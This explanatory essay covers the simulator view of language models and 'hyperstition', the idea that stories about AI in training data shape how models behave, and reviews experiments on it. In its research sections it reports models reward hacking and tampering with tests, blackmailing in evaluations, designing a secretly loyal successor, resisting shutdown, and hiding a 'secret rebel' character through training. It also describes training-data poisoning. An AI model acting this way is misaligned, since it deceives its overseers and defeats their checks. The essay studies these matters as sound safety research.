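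Shanahan and Singler made this link that November, in a part of their article called "Alignment Through Hyperstition". They argued that the stories about AI in a model's training data determine which characters it can role-play, so new stories can change the characters. This is the earliest clear published statement of the link, although somebody may well have made the point before on X or in a chat room. They took the mechanism from a 2023 paper on role play that Shanahan had written with McDonell and Reynolds. Janus has described that paper as another presentation of the ideas in *Simulators*.

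By the following summer, people could mention hyperstition in this context without explaining the connection. In the discussion under *the void* (2025), an essay about the characters of AI assistants, one reader said that people around Janus were trying to get positive material about AI into training data, and called this "a deliberate attempt at hyperstition". The reader's example was a body of writing about Leilan, a goddess-like character that explorers had found in GPT-3's output. Others have pursued the idea by generating text in bulk. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron announced 5,000 AI-generated novels that retell old plots with a kindly AI added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a helpful AI companion.

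### Weighing characters by Bayes' rule

On the simulator view, a prompt specifies a world and the model continues it. If that world includes an AI, the model has to give it a character. A base model can only have learned from text how AIs behave, and until recently most of the text in which an AI did anything interesting was fiction.

A model that gives probabilities for the next token also gives a probability for any whole text. For a text of *n* tokens, this is

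P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". If "I" has a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "obey" has 0.02 after "I", and "you" has 0.3 after "I obey", then "I obey you" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0006. Taking −log of the product turns it into a sum, and each term in the sum is the penalty for one token. So a program that lowers the penalties is making the texts in the corpus more probable.

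Nothing in this formula mentions characters. They come in because a text usually leaves open who or what is producing it. As the *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* puts it in an earlier version, models generally have too little information to pick out the one true process behind the text in front of them. A good predictor in that position has to spread its bets. If *c* stands for a possible character, its prediction is an average over the characters:

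P(next | context) = Σ P(c | context) × P(next | c, context)

The sum runs over every character *c*, and Bayes' rule gives the weights. A character's new weight is its starting weight times the probability that it would have produced the context, divided by the sum of these products over all characters.

An invented example has only two characters, a loyal AI and a rebellious one. The corpus contains more stories about rebellious machines, so the loyal character starts with a weight of 0.3 and the rebellious one with 0.7. The context then includes a line in which the AI admits a mistake it could easily have hidden. A loyal AI would say this with probability 0.8, and a rebellious one with probability 0.2.

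| Character | Starting weight | Likelihood of the line | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Rebellious AI | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Suppose people had written more stories about loyal machines, so that both characters start with a weight of 0.5. The same line then gives products of 0.40 and 0.10, and the loyal character's weight rises to 0.8.

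The difference affects what the AI does next. Suppose the loyal AI would switch off its monitoring in 1% of such scenes and the rebellious one in 50%. With the first corpus, the chance that the model writes the AI switching off its monitoring is 0.63 × 0.01 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 19%. With the second corpus it is about 11%, so the new stories nearly halve the risk even though they are not in the prompt.

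But the corpus matters less as evidence builds up. After a second line of the same strength, the loyal character has a weight of 0.87 with the first corpus and 0.94 with the second. After five such lines, both figures are above 0.99. So if this account is right, stories about AI should matter most when the context is short or ambiguous.

A character's starting weight also depends on more than how many stories include it, because models learn which characters appear in which kinds of document. HAL 9000, for example, belongs in a film script. Even if 70% of fictional AIs were rebels, a rebel could have a weight close to zero in a conversation about a late parcel. For fiction to shape an assistant, the model has to treat a real conversation as something like the stories. That seems more likely in a dramatic scenario, such as the blackmail test that Kutasov and colleagues studied.

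A rule in a model's context can also make the behaviour it forbids more likely, at least in a model with little post-training. Microsoft told its Bing chatbot, internally named Sydney, not to discuss sentience or disagree with the user. Janus thought that these rules implied a Sydney who needed restraining and "probably despises its chains". People seldom forbid what nobody would do, so a rule is evidence about the character it applies to. Suppose a resentful AI and a contented AI start out equally likely, and the rule is four times as likely to appear in a text about the resentful one. By Bayes' theorem, the rule then raises the probability of the resentful AI from 0.5 to 0.8.

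### Is there an actor behind the roles?

Role play is the main rival to simulation as a description of what models do. The two sound alike, but role play suggests a performer. Gwern Branwen, the essayist whose name appears in *Prophecies*, once said that anyone who uses GPT for long enough comes to see it as an agent that only cares about playing lots of roles. Janus found this as unnatural as treating physics as an agent that only cares about obeying the laws of physics. In Janus's view, GPT role-plays without there being a role-player. Soon after GPT-3 came out, the philosopher David Chalmers had compared it to a chameleon that takes the shape of many agents, which is closer to Gwern's picture, and to an engine that can drive many agents, which is closer to Janus's.

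Shanahan and Singler used the language of role play without claiming that a performer was behind the role. This let them attribute Claude's spiritual speeches to a role.

The difference matters to anyone who hopes to improve AI by writing kinder stories. If only the characters have goals, better characters are most of what is needed. But if a performer with its own aims is playing them, kinder stories might only teach it to play kind parts more convincingly. It is hard to tell from transcripts which is true, because a good performance of kindness reads the same in both cases. For base models, Janus's description has the advantage of assuming less, since nothing in their training requires a performer. It is less secure for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards a model's own output.

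### Do language models simulate anything?

Many of the essay's critics think its central word is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the underlying point in the post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Some web pages contain a hash, a scrambled code that a computer produces from a piece of text, followed by the original text. The page's author started with the text and computed the hash from it, which is easy. A model reading from left to right gets the hash first and has to predict the text, which is practically impossible. Simulating the author wouldn't help, because the author never solved that problem. Prediction can therefore require abilities that the text's writers didn't have.

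A reviewer of *Simulators* concluded that its main thesis was false. The reviewer expected models to do a lot of ordinary problem-solving internally, much as an actor in a historical film thinks about the period and plans how to get through a hard scene. The reviewer had also seen people draw bad conclusions from the essay, such as that a model of human writing can never do better than humans. Models have since outperformed people at many tasks.

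Defenders replied that the review had misread the claim. They took the simulation to be the text as it grows token by token, and said Janus made no claim about how the network computes each token. One of them distinguished behavioural simulators, which reproduce the output of a process, from procedural simulators, which reproduce its inner steps. Base models are clearly behavioural simulators, but probably not procedural ones.

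This reply saves the essay but weakens its claim. The reviewer asked what calling a model a "simulator" still predicts, since AlphaZero, a game-playing program, also moves step by step from one state to the next. A defender answered that AlphaZero wouldn't continue in the style of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, if it were shown the first 20 moves of one of his games. It plays the move it rates best, whoever made the earlier ones. A base model, however, continues in the manner of whatever it has been given, and hyperstition depends on this difference. If models ignored the style and character of their context and always wrote the best possible sentence, a corpus full of murderous robots could teach them facts about films but wouldn't give them characters to imitate.

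### What post-training leaves open

*Simulators* was about base models, and ChatGPT arrived soon after it. In *Janus' simulators*, Scott Alexander (2023) introduced the essay to the much larger readership of the blog Astral Codex Ten and extended its ideas to ChatGPT. Following the blogger nostalgebraist, he described ChatGPT as GPT playing one character, the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. On this view, the assistant is still in character when it says that it is a language model. The statement is true, but the assistant would claim to be Darth Vader if human raters had rewarded that instead.

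This suggests an objection to the idea of hyperstition by training. If post-training makes a model play the same polite character every time, the villains in its training data may no longer matter. Post-training supplies a great deal of evidence about who is speaking, and as the arithmetic above shows, evidence can quickly overwhelm a starting weight.

Nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025) gives the best answer. It argues that developers left most of the assistant's character blank, and that the model filled the gap partly from what people write about language models. The problem is also circular, because the assistant describes itself as a language model. To predict what the assistant would do, the model has to draw on evidence of how language models behave, and much of that evidence is text in which people speculate about it.

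A reader commenting on nostalgebraist's essay added that many different characters would behave well throughout post-training, including some that are only pretending. On this view, text about misaligned AI affects which of these characters the model ends up with.

Bayes' rule shows why more training might not help. Suppose there are three characters, a loyal AI with a starting weight of 0.3, an open rebel with 0.6 and a secret rebel with 0.1. Thousands of examples of good behaviour reduce the open rebel's weight to almost zero. But the secret rebel behaves exactly like the loyal AI during training, so no number of such examples can change the 3 to 1 ratio between their weights. The loyal AI ends with about 0.75 and the secret rebel with about 0.25. If the corpus had contained fewer stories about secret rebels, so that this character started at 0.02, it would have ended at about 0.06.

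Post-training changes the model's weights and can produce habits that no character in the corpus had. People also disagree about how large hyperstition's effect is. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied to nostalgebraist that he agreed with nearly everything in the essay except the idea that talking about possible future misalignment has a substantial effect.

Anthropic's 2026 work on persona selection develops the simulator view further. It holds that a model learns to play many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. Hyperstition can still occur under this account because the characters come from the training corpus, but the extent of its effect depends on how thoroughly post-training replaces the assistant's original traits.

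A reader discussing *the void* raised other evidence that models acquire a character rather than just a set of separate habits. In experiments on what researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code also made it hostile in conversations unrelated to code. This is easier to explain if the training gave more weight to a malicious character, who would write bad code and also be unpleasant in other ways, than if the model learned only a habit about code. But the same reader pointed out that models sometimes cheat on tasks or resist being shut down, although the assistant, when asked, says it would never do so. The character a model has learned can therefore differ from the one it describes.

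The reader proposed an experiment to find the source of such gaps. Developers could train an assistant to answer as Abraham Lincoln would, and judge its replies by how consistent they are with his writings. Lincoln was a real person with a coherent character, so if the odd behaviour disappeared in the Lincoln model, the fault would probably lie in how developers had written the usual assistant.

The practical lesson for nostalgebraist was that developers are writing a character whether they mean to or not, and should do it properly. In a reply under *the void*, nostalgebraist complained that people describe in great detail how an AI could go wrong but treat its virtues as an afterthought, and asked for equally vivid descriptions of an AI worth having, without censorship of the warnings. A reader had objected that *the void* was another gloomy text about AI that models would learn from, and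 nostalgebraist admitted to having worried about that.

### Does a network really weigh characters?

One critic of *Simulators* mocked its explanations as empty, because whatever GPT-4 says, a believer can answer that the model was simulating a person who would say it. The same objection applies to the Bayesian version. After a chatbot has threatened somebody, anyone can say that the villain must have had a high weight, but unless the weights can be measured beforehand, this only restates that the chatbot made a threat.

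There is some evidence that language models can identify who wrote a text. Janus gave GPT-4's base model the text of two forum comments and measured the probability it assigned to the real author's name. This was about 92% for a comment by Gwern and about 6% for one by the researcher Beth Barnes. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, replied that Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. Pfau had tested GPT-3 on new tweets from accounts with over 10,000 followers. After a rough correction for tweets that revealed their authors, Pfau estimated its accuracy at about 10%, which is still far better than guessing among so many accounts.

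So a model can extract a surprising amount of information about an author from a short text, and its uncertainty is graded, as Bayes' rule would require. This doesn't show that the network keeps anything like a list of characters with a weight for each. To show that, researchers would have to find activity inside the network that rises and falls with the supposed weights, then change that activity and see whether the output shifts from one character to another by the amount the formula predicts.

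Bayes' rule describes what an ideal predictor would do, and training pushes models in that direction. A real network may follow the rule closely on inputs similar to its training data and badly on others. The figures of 0.63 and 0.8 help show which way an effect should go and roughly when it should be large, but we shouldn't expect to measure those values in an actual model.

### Which idea shaped the other?

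The influence that can be documented runs from the simulator view to hyperstition. The dates make it unlikely that hyperstition framed the simulator view, since *Simulators* came out in 2022 and the explorers' earliest firmly dated uses of "hyperstition" are from 2024. Janus had read some Land by the time *Prophecies* quoted him, and Land may have influenced the mood of *Simulators*. But its arguments rest on statistics, an analogy with physics and many hours of using GPT-3, not on the CCRU's work. The argument in Shanahan and Singler's article, by contrast, depends on an account of how a story in a corpus comes to affect a model's behaviour, and the article took that account from the simulator view and its restatement as role play.

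Even without the simulator view, anyone who thinks that models learn from text has a reason to expect text about AI to affect them. The simulator view adds that the effect should work through characters, so traits should tend to appear together, as they did in the model trained on insecure code. It also implies that the effect should be strongest when a conversation resembles stories about AI and leaves the AI's character open. But hyperstition doesn't strictly follow from the simulator view, because context or post-training may outweigh hostile stories and keep them from producing a hostile assistant. The view also has no bearing on hyperstition in the investment sense, which works through people.

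The simulator view also gives a new use to the CCRU's phrase "degrees of realization," from *Lemurian Time War*. A treacherous computer in a novel does only what its author wrote. When a base model plays the same computer for a page, it can answer a question the author never thought of. An assistant that had picked up some of the computer's character could talk to millions of people and have access to their files.

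## How did alignment researchers make the idea testable, and what have the tests found?

Land called hyperstition an experimental science, but the CCRU could not test it with a controlled experiment. Nobody can repeat the 1990s without the word "cyberspace" to see whether less money goes into networks. Language models are easier to study because a researcher can train two models that differ only in their training data and compare how they behave.

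Alexander Turner argued for testing the idea in his post on self-fulfilling misalignment, published under the name TurnTrout on 2 March 2025. He asked for a series of experiments, each to go ahead only if the previous one found something. Researchers would build a dataset to measure the problem in existing models and then compare remedies on a small scale, after which an AI company would try the remedies on a large scale. In the comments, someone suggested training a small model on gloomy essays to see whether it got worse. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that the more interesting test would be to sprinkle "doom text" through an ordinary pretraining corpus.

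The CCRU's word became a research label later that year, when Shallow Review listed "Hyperstition studies" in its survey of AI safety. The entry names Turner and Kyle O'Brien, who worked on the experiment by Tice and colleagues. It lists both an Anthropic experiment and Shanahan and Singler's article as outputs. This placed the explorers and the experimenters in one field, although only an experiment can show that a text changed a model.

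The label covers claims of very different strength. The experiments strongly support the claim that a large amount of added text can shift a model's behaviour, and give some support to the claim that the ordinary web text companies already collect does so. They barely test the boldest claim, that a single published story can shift it.

### Documents about cheating

The Anthropic experiment came out in January 2025, before Turner's post. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model that has to write a program might tamper with the test that checks it.

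The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents, one of about 150 million tokens describing a world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and one of about 92 million describing a world in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but never demonstrated it, so a model couldn't copy an example. Both sets used the relevant vocabulary about equally often. This was a good design because it separated the effect of what the documents claimed from the effect of mere exposure to the subject.

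In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents that said Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on the other set. In a model from Anthropic's small Haiku range, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. One of the other models didn't get worse with the first set, and another didn't get better with the second. Tampering with the test, the most blatant form of cheating, remained very rare. The model trained on the first set tried it in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither.

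Realistic post-training reduced the tampering to about zero. Some milder effects survived, such as agreeing with a user's politics, but were much weaker. Another result is more worrying because it shows that training on a text can leave a tendency that a test misses and later training brings out. The researchers trained some models to be helpful until they showed little focus on reward, then trained them again in an environment that encouraged hacking. Models that had earlier been trained on text saying that Claude cheats went on to reason about reward much more than the others.

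Hu and colleagues asked readers to treat their findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and acknowledged that the amount of text was unnatural.

### Training models from scratch

Tice and colleagues ran the test that commenters under Turner's post had called for. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, for about $35,000 each, and varied the text about AI in the training data. They used other models to write nearly 15 million documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and passages of science fiction. In each document, an AI faces a high-stakes choice, which it gets right in one set of documents and wrong in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the training text of the model trained on it.

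Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions from texts about AI safety. One question, based on AI 2027, puts the model being tested in charge of designing its successor. The model can make the successor share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. When tested after post-training, the models also received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

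| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, which persisted after post-training. The effect extended to 1,503 questions from a safety textbook, even though nobody had written documents to match them. The share of misaligned answers to these questions fell from 40% to 6%, so the models had learned more than specific answers.

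A model given documents about misaligned AI throughout its training behaved better after post-training than one trained only on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it. But a model given such documents only at the end of training, and about a tenth as many of them, behaved worse than the one trained only on web text.

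The test is crude, because choosing between two written options is very different from running a company's servers. The researchers could afford only one training run for each corpus, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size that wasn't trained on any of these documents, chose the misaligned option only 8% of the time with the same instruction, so a model can evidently do well on this test for other reasons.

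### Does ordinary web text already do it?

The best evidence about ordinary web text is the 14-point gap between the base model trained on it and the one trained with most text about AI removed. The filter removed more than stories about hostile machines, so the gap doesn't show which kind of text was responsible.

Part of the 14-point gap may come from how the models answer multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. Any tendency to choose by position therefore pulls a score towards 50%, and the model trained on ordinary web text had the strongest tendency. If a model that would otherwise choose the misaligned option 31% of the time answered one question in five by position alone, its score would be 0.8 × 31% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 35%. A bias of that size, near the top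 of the usual range for these models, would explain roughly four of the 14 points. The remaining ten or so would still be a real difference, but post-training shrinks the whole gap to about six points.

Anthropic explained Claude's blackmail by saying that the model had fallen back on what it learned from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* brought this explanation to a wider public in May 2026. To test the explanation, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The model did better in blackmail tests and similar ones, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

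This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but much weaker evidence about what caused the blackmail, because good stories might help whatever the cause was. To test the explanation directly, Anthropic would have to train a model without the science fiction and see whether it still blackmailed people. The comparison model in the story experiment was not given the story stage of training at all, so we don't know how much the same amount of other fiction would have helped.

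Stories about people may also affect how AI models behave. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) describes models trained on 6,000 stories with human characters. In one set, helpful characters responded to a cue by talking about bees, and dismissive ones by talking about crows. After training, the AI assistant tended to pick up the habits of the characters it resembled. This makes it more plausible that Claude learned blackmail from stories about human blackmailers, as one critic of Anthropic's explanation had suggested. But the training was concentrated, whereas a pretraining corpus contains far more stories, with conflicting influences.

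### Do the effects hold up in larger models?

OpenAI repeated part of the experiment by Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. OpenAI's March 2026 post, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three versions of the model. (Midtraining is a late stage of predictive training, between the main pretraining and post-training.) One version was trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

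On the multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, that order did not hold. On most of those tests, both versions trained on documents behaved as well as or better than the version trained on none, and which documents they were trained on made little difference. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about misaligned AI did best. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions had about the same average score.

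OpenAI suggests that reading about misalignment of either kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour faster. If that is right, these documents teach the model about a topic more than they give it a character to imitate. That would be hard to reconcile with the simulator account, on which a villain in the corpus should make villainy more likely.

Anthropic got more durable results. Kutasov and colleagues combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution and reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The two companies' results don't strictly conflict, since Anthropic's documents described Claude's own character in detail and its later training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's training rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic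 also found that 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas worked about as well as roughly 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different set of principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning (further training on examples). The models ended up with different values. This is useful because examples of good behaviour seldom show the reason for it, and documents can explain it.

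Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well such lessons persist, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job assigning ships to trade routes. Some models trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

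The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still explained and endorsed the charter about as well as before, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change.

The documents were also a poor substitute for examples. In another experiment, the later training demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Documents covering the other two raised the largest model's compliance with them from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The benefit was smaller still when the documents described those two rules instead of demonstrating them. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning in place of examples, one model quoted the charter in its reasoning and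 then chose the profitable ship anyway.

Baines and colleagues' result shows how easily a small amount of later training can outweigh a large amount of earlier training on text. But their test used a shipping game with invented rules, which has little to do with science fiction, and the companies may have better methods than the ones the researchers could reconstruct from public information.

A second study from September 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*, reached a similar result with a different method. The researchers trained a model with 70 billion weights on about 200 million tokens that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in a developer's tests. They hoped that a model which believed this could learn to hack without becoming hostile in general, but the documents didn't provide that protection. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI had also failed to stop misbehaviour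 from spreading in this way.

### Novels about kind machines

Hyperstition AI, the most literal attempt to use the idea, produced the 5,000 novels that Aaron Silverbook announced in *Silicon Morality Plays*. The hypothesis was that a model trained on enough text about helpful AI would form better expectations of how an AI should behave, and would act on them.

Silverbook borrowed existing plots because models are bad at inventing their own. Models lose track of what a story has set up and fail to end it at the right point. For the first 2,000 or so novels, Silverbook's team asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to summarise popular fiction in the public domain, step by step. The summaries were often confused, so the next 3,000 outlines came from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. The team added three random storytelling devices and several pages of writing advice to each one. Silverbook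 described some of the results as "nearly enjoyable to read".

The next project was a set of stories about a kind of guardian angel that loves humanity and follows Anthropic's constitution under pressure. The team wanted a name that wasn't in the model's training data, so that the model would learn about the angel only from the stories. They first chose an obscure diamond symbol, but switched to "XXF" after a reader pointed out that "spiralists", people who share mystical writing about AI online, were already using the symbol. The XXF stories on the project's Hugging Face account, jayterwahl, were last updated on 18 December 2025. Silverbook wrote, "I don't really expect this to work," but the idea took few resources to try.

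The stories mostly didn't work. Tice and colleagues, who thank Silverbook's team for supplying stories, tested two collections that match these descriptions. One contained 5,219 works of fiction with kind AIs, including the altered *Huckleberry Finn*, and totaled about 880 million tokens. The other contained 28,872 stories about the specially named being. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents written for the main experiment. A model told that it was the special being chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. But most text about AI had also been filtered out of its training data, and that filtering alone improved a model trained without any stories.

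Tice and colleagues offer several explanations. Their main documents resembled the test questions much more closely than the novels did. Novels also spend most of their length on scenery and plot, so only a small share of the text shows a character behaving admirably. A small model may be unable to generalize from Jim's kindness to Huck in *Huckleberry Finn* to a decision about its own successor.

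Anthropic's stories suggest that fiction can work in a different form. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to their other documents, and misbehaviour in the tests fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, compared with nearly 170,000 for the novels. The stories also described the AI's reasons and feelings as it made a decision, and many were about situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The models were also more capable, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't know what makes a story helpful.

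### The eye disease that didn't exist

The best-known case of a planted text concerns a disease rather than an AI's character. In early 2024, a Swedish team led by Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". Mind Matters lists other clues that the work was fake, including thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy and a statement that the entire paper was made up. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot presented the disease as real, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026).

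*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) presents this as a concept passing into later models without first having spread widely, and connects it with hyperstition. That would make it the best evidence that a few documents can affect a model through training. Judging by the timing, though, the first answers probably came from web search. Mind Matters quotes a report in *Nature* that major systems began repeating claims about the disease within weeks. Collecting new text, training a model on it and releasing the result normally takes months, while a chatbot with web search can find a new page almost at once.

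Later answers could have come from training data or web search, since models trained after early 2024 may have had the preprints in their training data. Osmanovic Thunström told an interviewer she hadn't expected preprints to be "weighed into the database as seriously as it was", which sounds like a description of training but doesn't show that training was the source. A simple test would be to turn off web search and question two models, one whose training data ends before the hoax and one whose data ends after it. Pollak and colleagues don't cite any such test.

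Even if some models did learn about bixonimania in training, the hoax would be weak evidence of how a story about AI affects a model. Nobody else had written about bixonimania, so a handful of pages was all a model could learn from, whereas a new story about a treacherous computer joins an enormous amount of other writing about computers. The hoax also changed what chatbots said about a disease, which is quite different from changing how they behave. And nobody developed the disease, so the fiction spread without becoming real.

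Researchers have tested the effect of far more text than a single story contains. A 2,000-word essay is about 2,700 tokens. Anthropic's smallest set of stories was equivalent to roughly 5,000 such essays. Hu and colleagues saw most of their effect after about 59 million tokens, or some 22,000 essays, and the documents that Tice and colleagues added at the end of training would make about 185,000. The researchers also trained their models on these texts in concentrated form, whereas a published essay is mixed in with trillions of other tokens.

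Tice and colleagues cite research on poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful text in training data, which found that the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. These attacks usually attach a behaviour to a rare phrase, so they resemble bixonimania more than a novel about a robot. Still, the finding shows that a text's share of the corpus isn't all that matters.

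### Should people write less about dangerous AI?

If writing about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous, people who publish warnings may be doing harm. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this concern within about a week of the experiment by Hu and colleagues. It advises people to limit public discussion of threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, and to share other ideas openly. This is more reasonable than a general call for silence, because one more essay about a robot uprising adds almost nothing to a corpus. The first description of a new way to deceive a monitoring system might be the only text on its subject, as the bixonimania papers were.

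The usual reply is that self-censorship would achieve very little. One comment under TurnTrout's post argued that it would make no difference among trillions of other tokens. Someone replied that they were relieved, because they had expected people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who worries about AI. Another commenter thought that writers had a smaller responsibility, which was to ask the owners of their websites to block the programs that collect training data.

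Filtering is done by the companies that train the models, and a few companies can act more easily than thousands of writers can agree to keep quiet. But a list of forbidden words removes useful discussion along with stories about AI villains, and if models also learn from stories about people, a filter for AI text will miss much of what matters. Tice and colleagues think filtering is best suited to particular material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Another option raised under TurnTrout's post is conditional pretraining, in which developers label undesirable text so that a model can learn from it without treating it as an example to follow.

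In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding text worked far better than filtering. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, makes a popular case for adding text, comparing developers to parents who tell their toddlers only about humanity's worst decisions. Finn calls it "predictable" that Claude acts like the AIs it has read about, which goes further than the evidence, but the recommendation to write better stories doesn't depend on that claim. Its weakness is that the effect may not last, since 164 contrary examples undid the effect of training on 190 million tokens in the shipping game.

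The experiments also give a reason to keep the warnings public. If someone keeps a threat private to protect future models, the people who would test for it won't know about it either. Tice and colleagues built their test from published warnings about AI, and many of their most effective documents describe an AI that considers doing something terrible and decides against it. Writing those documents required knowing what the terrible thing was. The model trained on almost no text about AI did worse than the one trained on text about such temptations and how to resist them.

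## Does hyperstition say more than "self-fulfilling prophecy"?

Turner calls the problem these experiments study "self-fulfilling misalignment", adapting "self-fulfilling prophecy", a phrase from 1940s sociology. Researchers can describe all of the experiments using Turner's term, without mentioning the CCRU. So "hyperstition" may only be a more exciting name for an old idea.

Land did not claim that the idea was wholly new. In the interview with Carstens, Land called hyperstition "the experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies", a way of studying or producing something that already had a name. In the same answer, Land also used the word for the ideas themselves and contrasted them with superstitions, which are merely false. Some later writers instead treat self-fulfilling prophecy as one kind of hyperstition, the kind that takes the form of a prediction.

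### The Last National Bank

The phrase comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) begins with a sentence by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." This applies even to beliefs that stay false. If people think a house is haunted, it may stand empty for years, but their belief doesn't make it haunted. Merton was interested in beliefs that become true because people hold them.

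Merton's example is the Last National, an invented bank that is solvent in 1932. A rumour starts that it can't pay its depositors. Some believe the rumour and withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, and each withdrawal leaves less for the rest. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it. By the end of the second day the bank really can't pay. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false "definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which makes it true.

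Whoever started the rumour can then point to the closed bank as proof of having been right. Merton thought that racial prejudice sustained itself in this way. White trade unionists excluded Black workers because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Black workers then had few ways into industry except the jobs that strikes left open, and the unionists cited their strikebreaking as evidence for the original belief. Merton argued that the exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, because strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had admitted them.

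The philosopher Karl Popper called a similar idea the Oedipus effect. In the Greek myth, a prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father leads his parents to abandon him, so he later fails to recognise his father and kills him. Popper's term covers any influence a prediction has on the event it predicts, including preventing it. Merton mentioned prevention only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy". The warnings about the millennium bug were suicidal prophecies if the repairs they prompted prevented the predicted failures.

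The sociologist Michael Biggs later made the definition stricter. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), he requires that someone act on a belief, that the action make the belief true, and that a different belief would have produced a different result. At least some of the people involved must also misunderstand what happened, thinking that the belief only reflected the facts. Biggs allows the belief to be "arbitrary" rather than false. If police charge a crowd that they think is violent and it fights back, it may make little sense to ask whether the crowd was already violent. What matters is that it would have gone home if the police had held back.

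Real banks only partly fit the parable. According to the research Biggs reviews, panics forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that panics often ruined such banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, which Biggs identifies as the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed had been in worse condition beforehand than those that survived. Sound banks could survive because large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their money in.

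### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

The rumour about the Last National came true by accident. A forecaster might deliberately try to publish a forecast that will still be right after people have reacted to it. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that this is possible in principle for elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed the same for prices.

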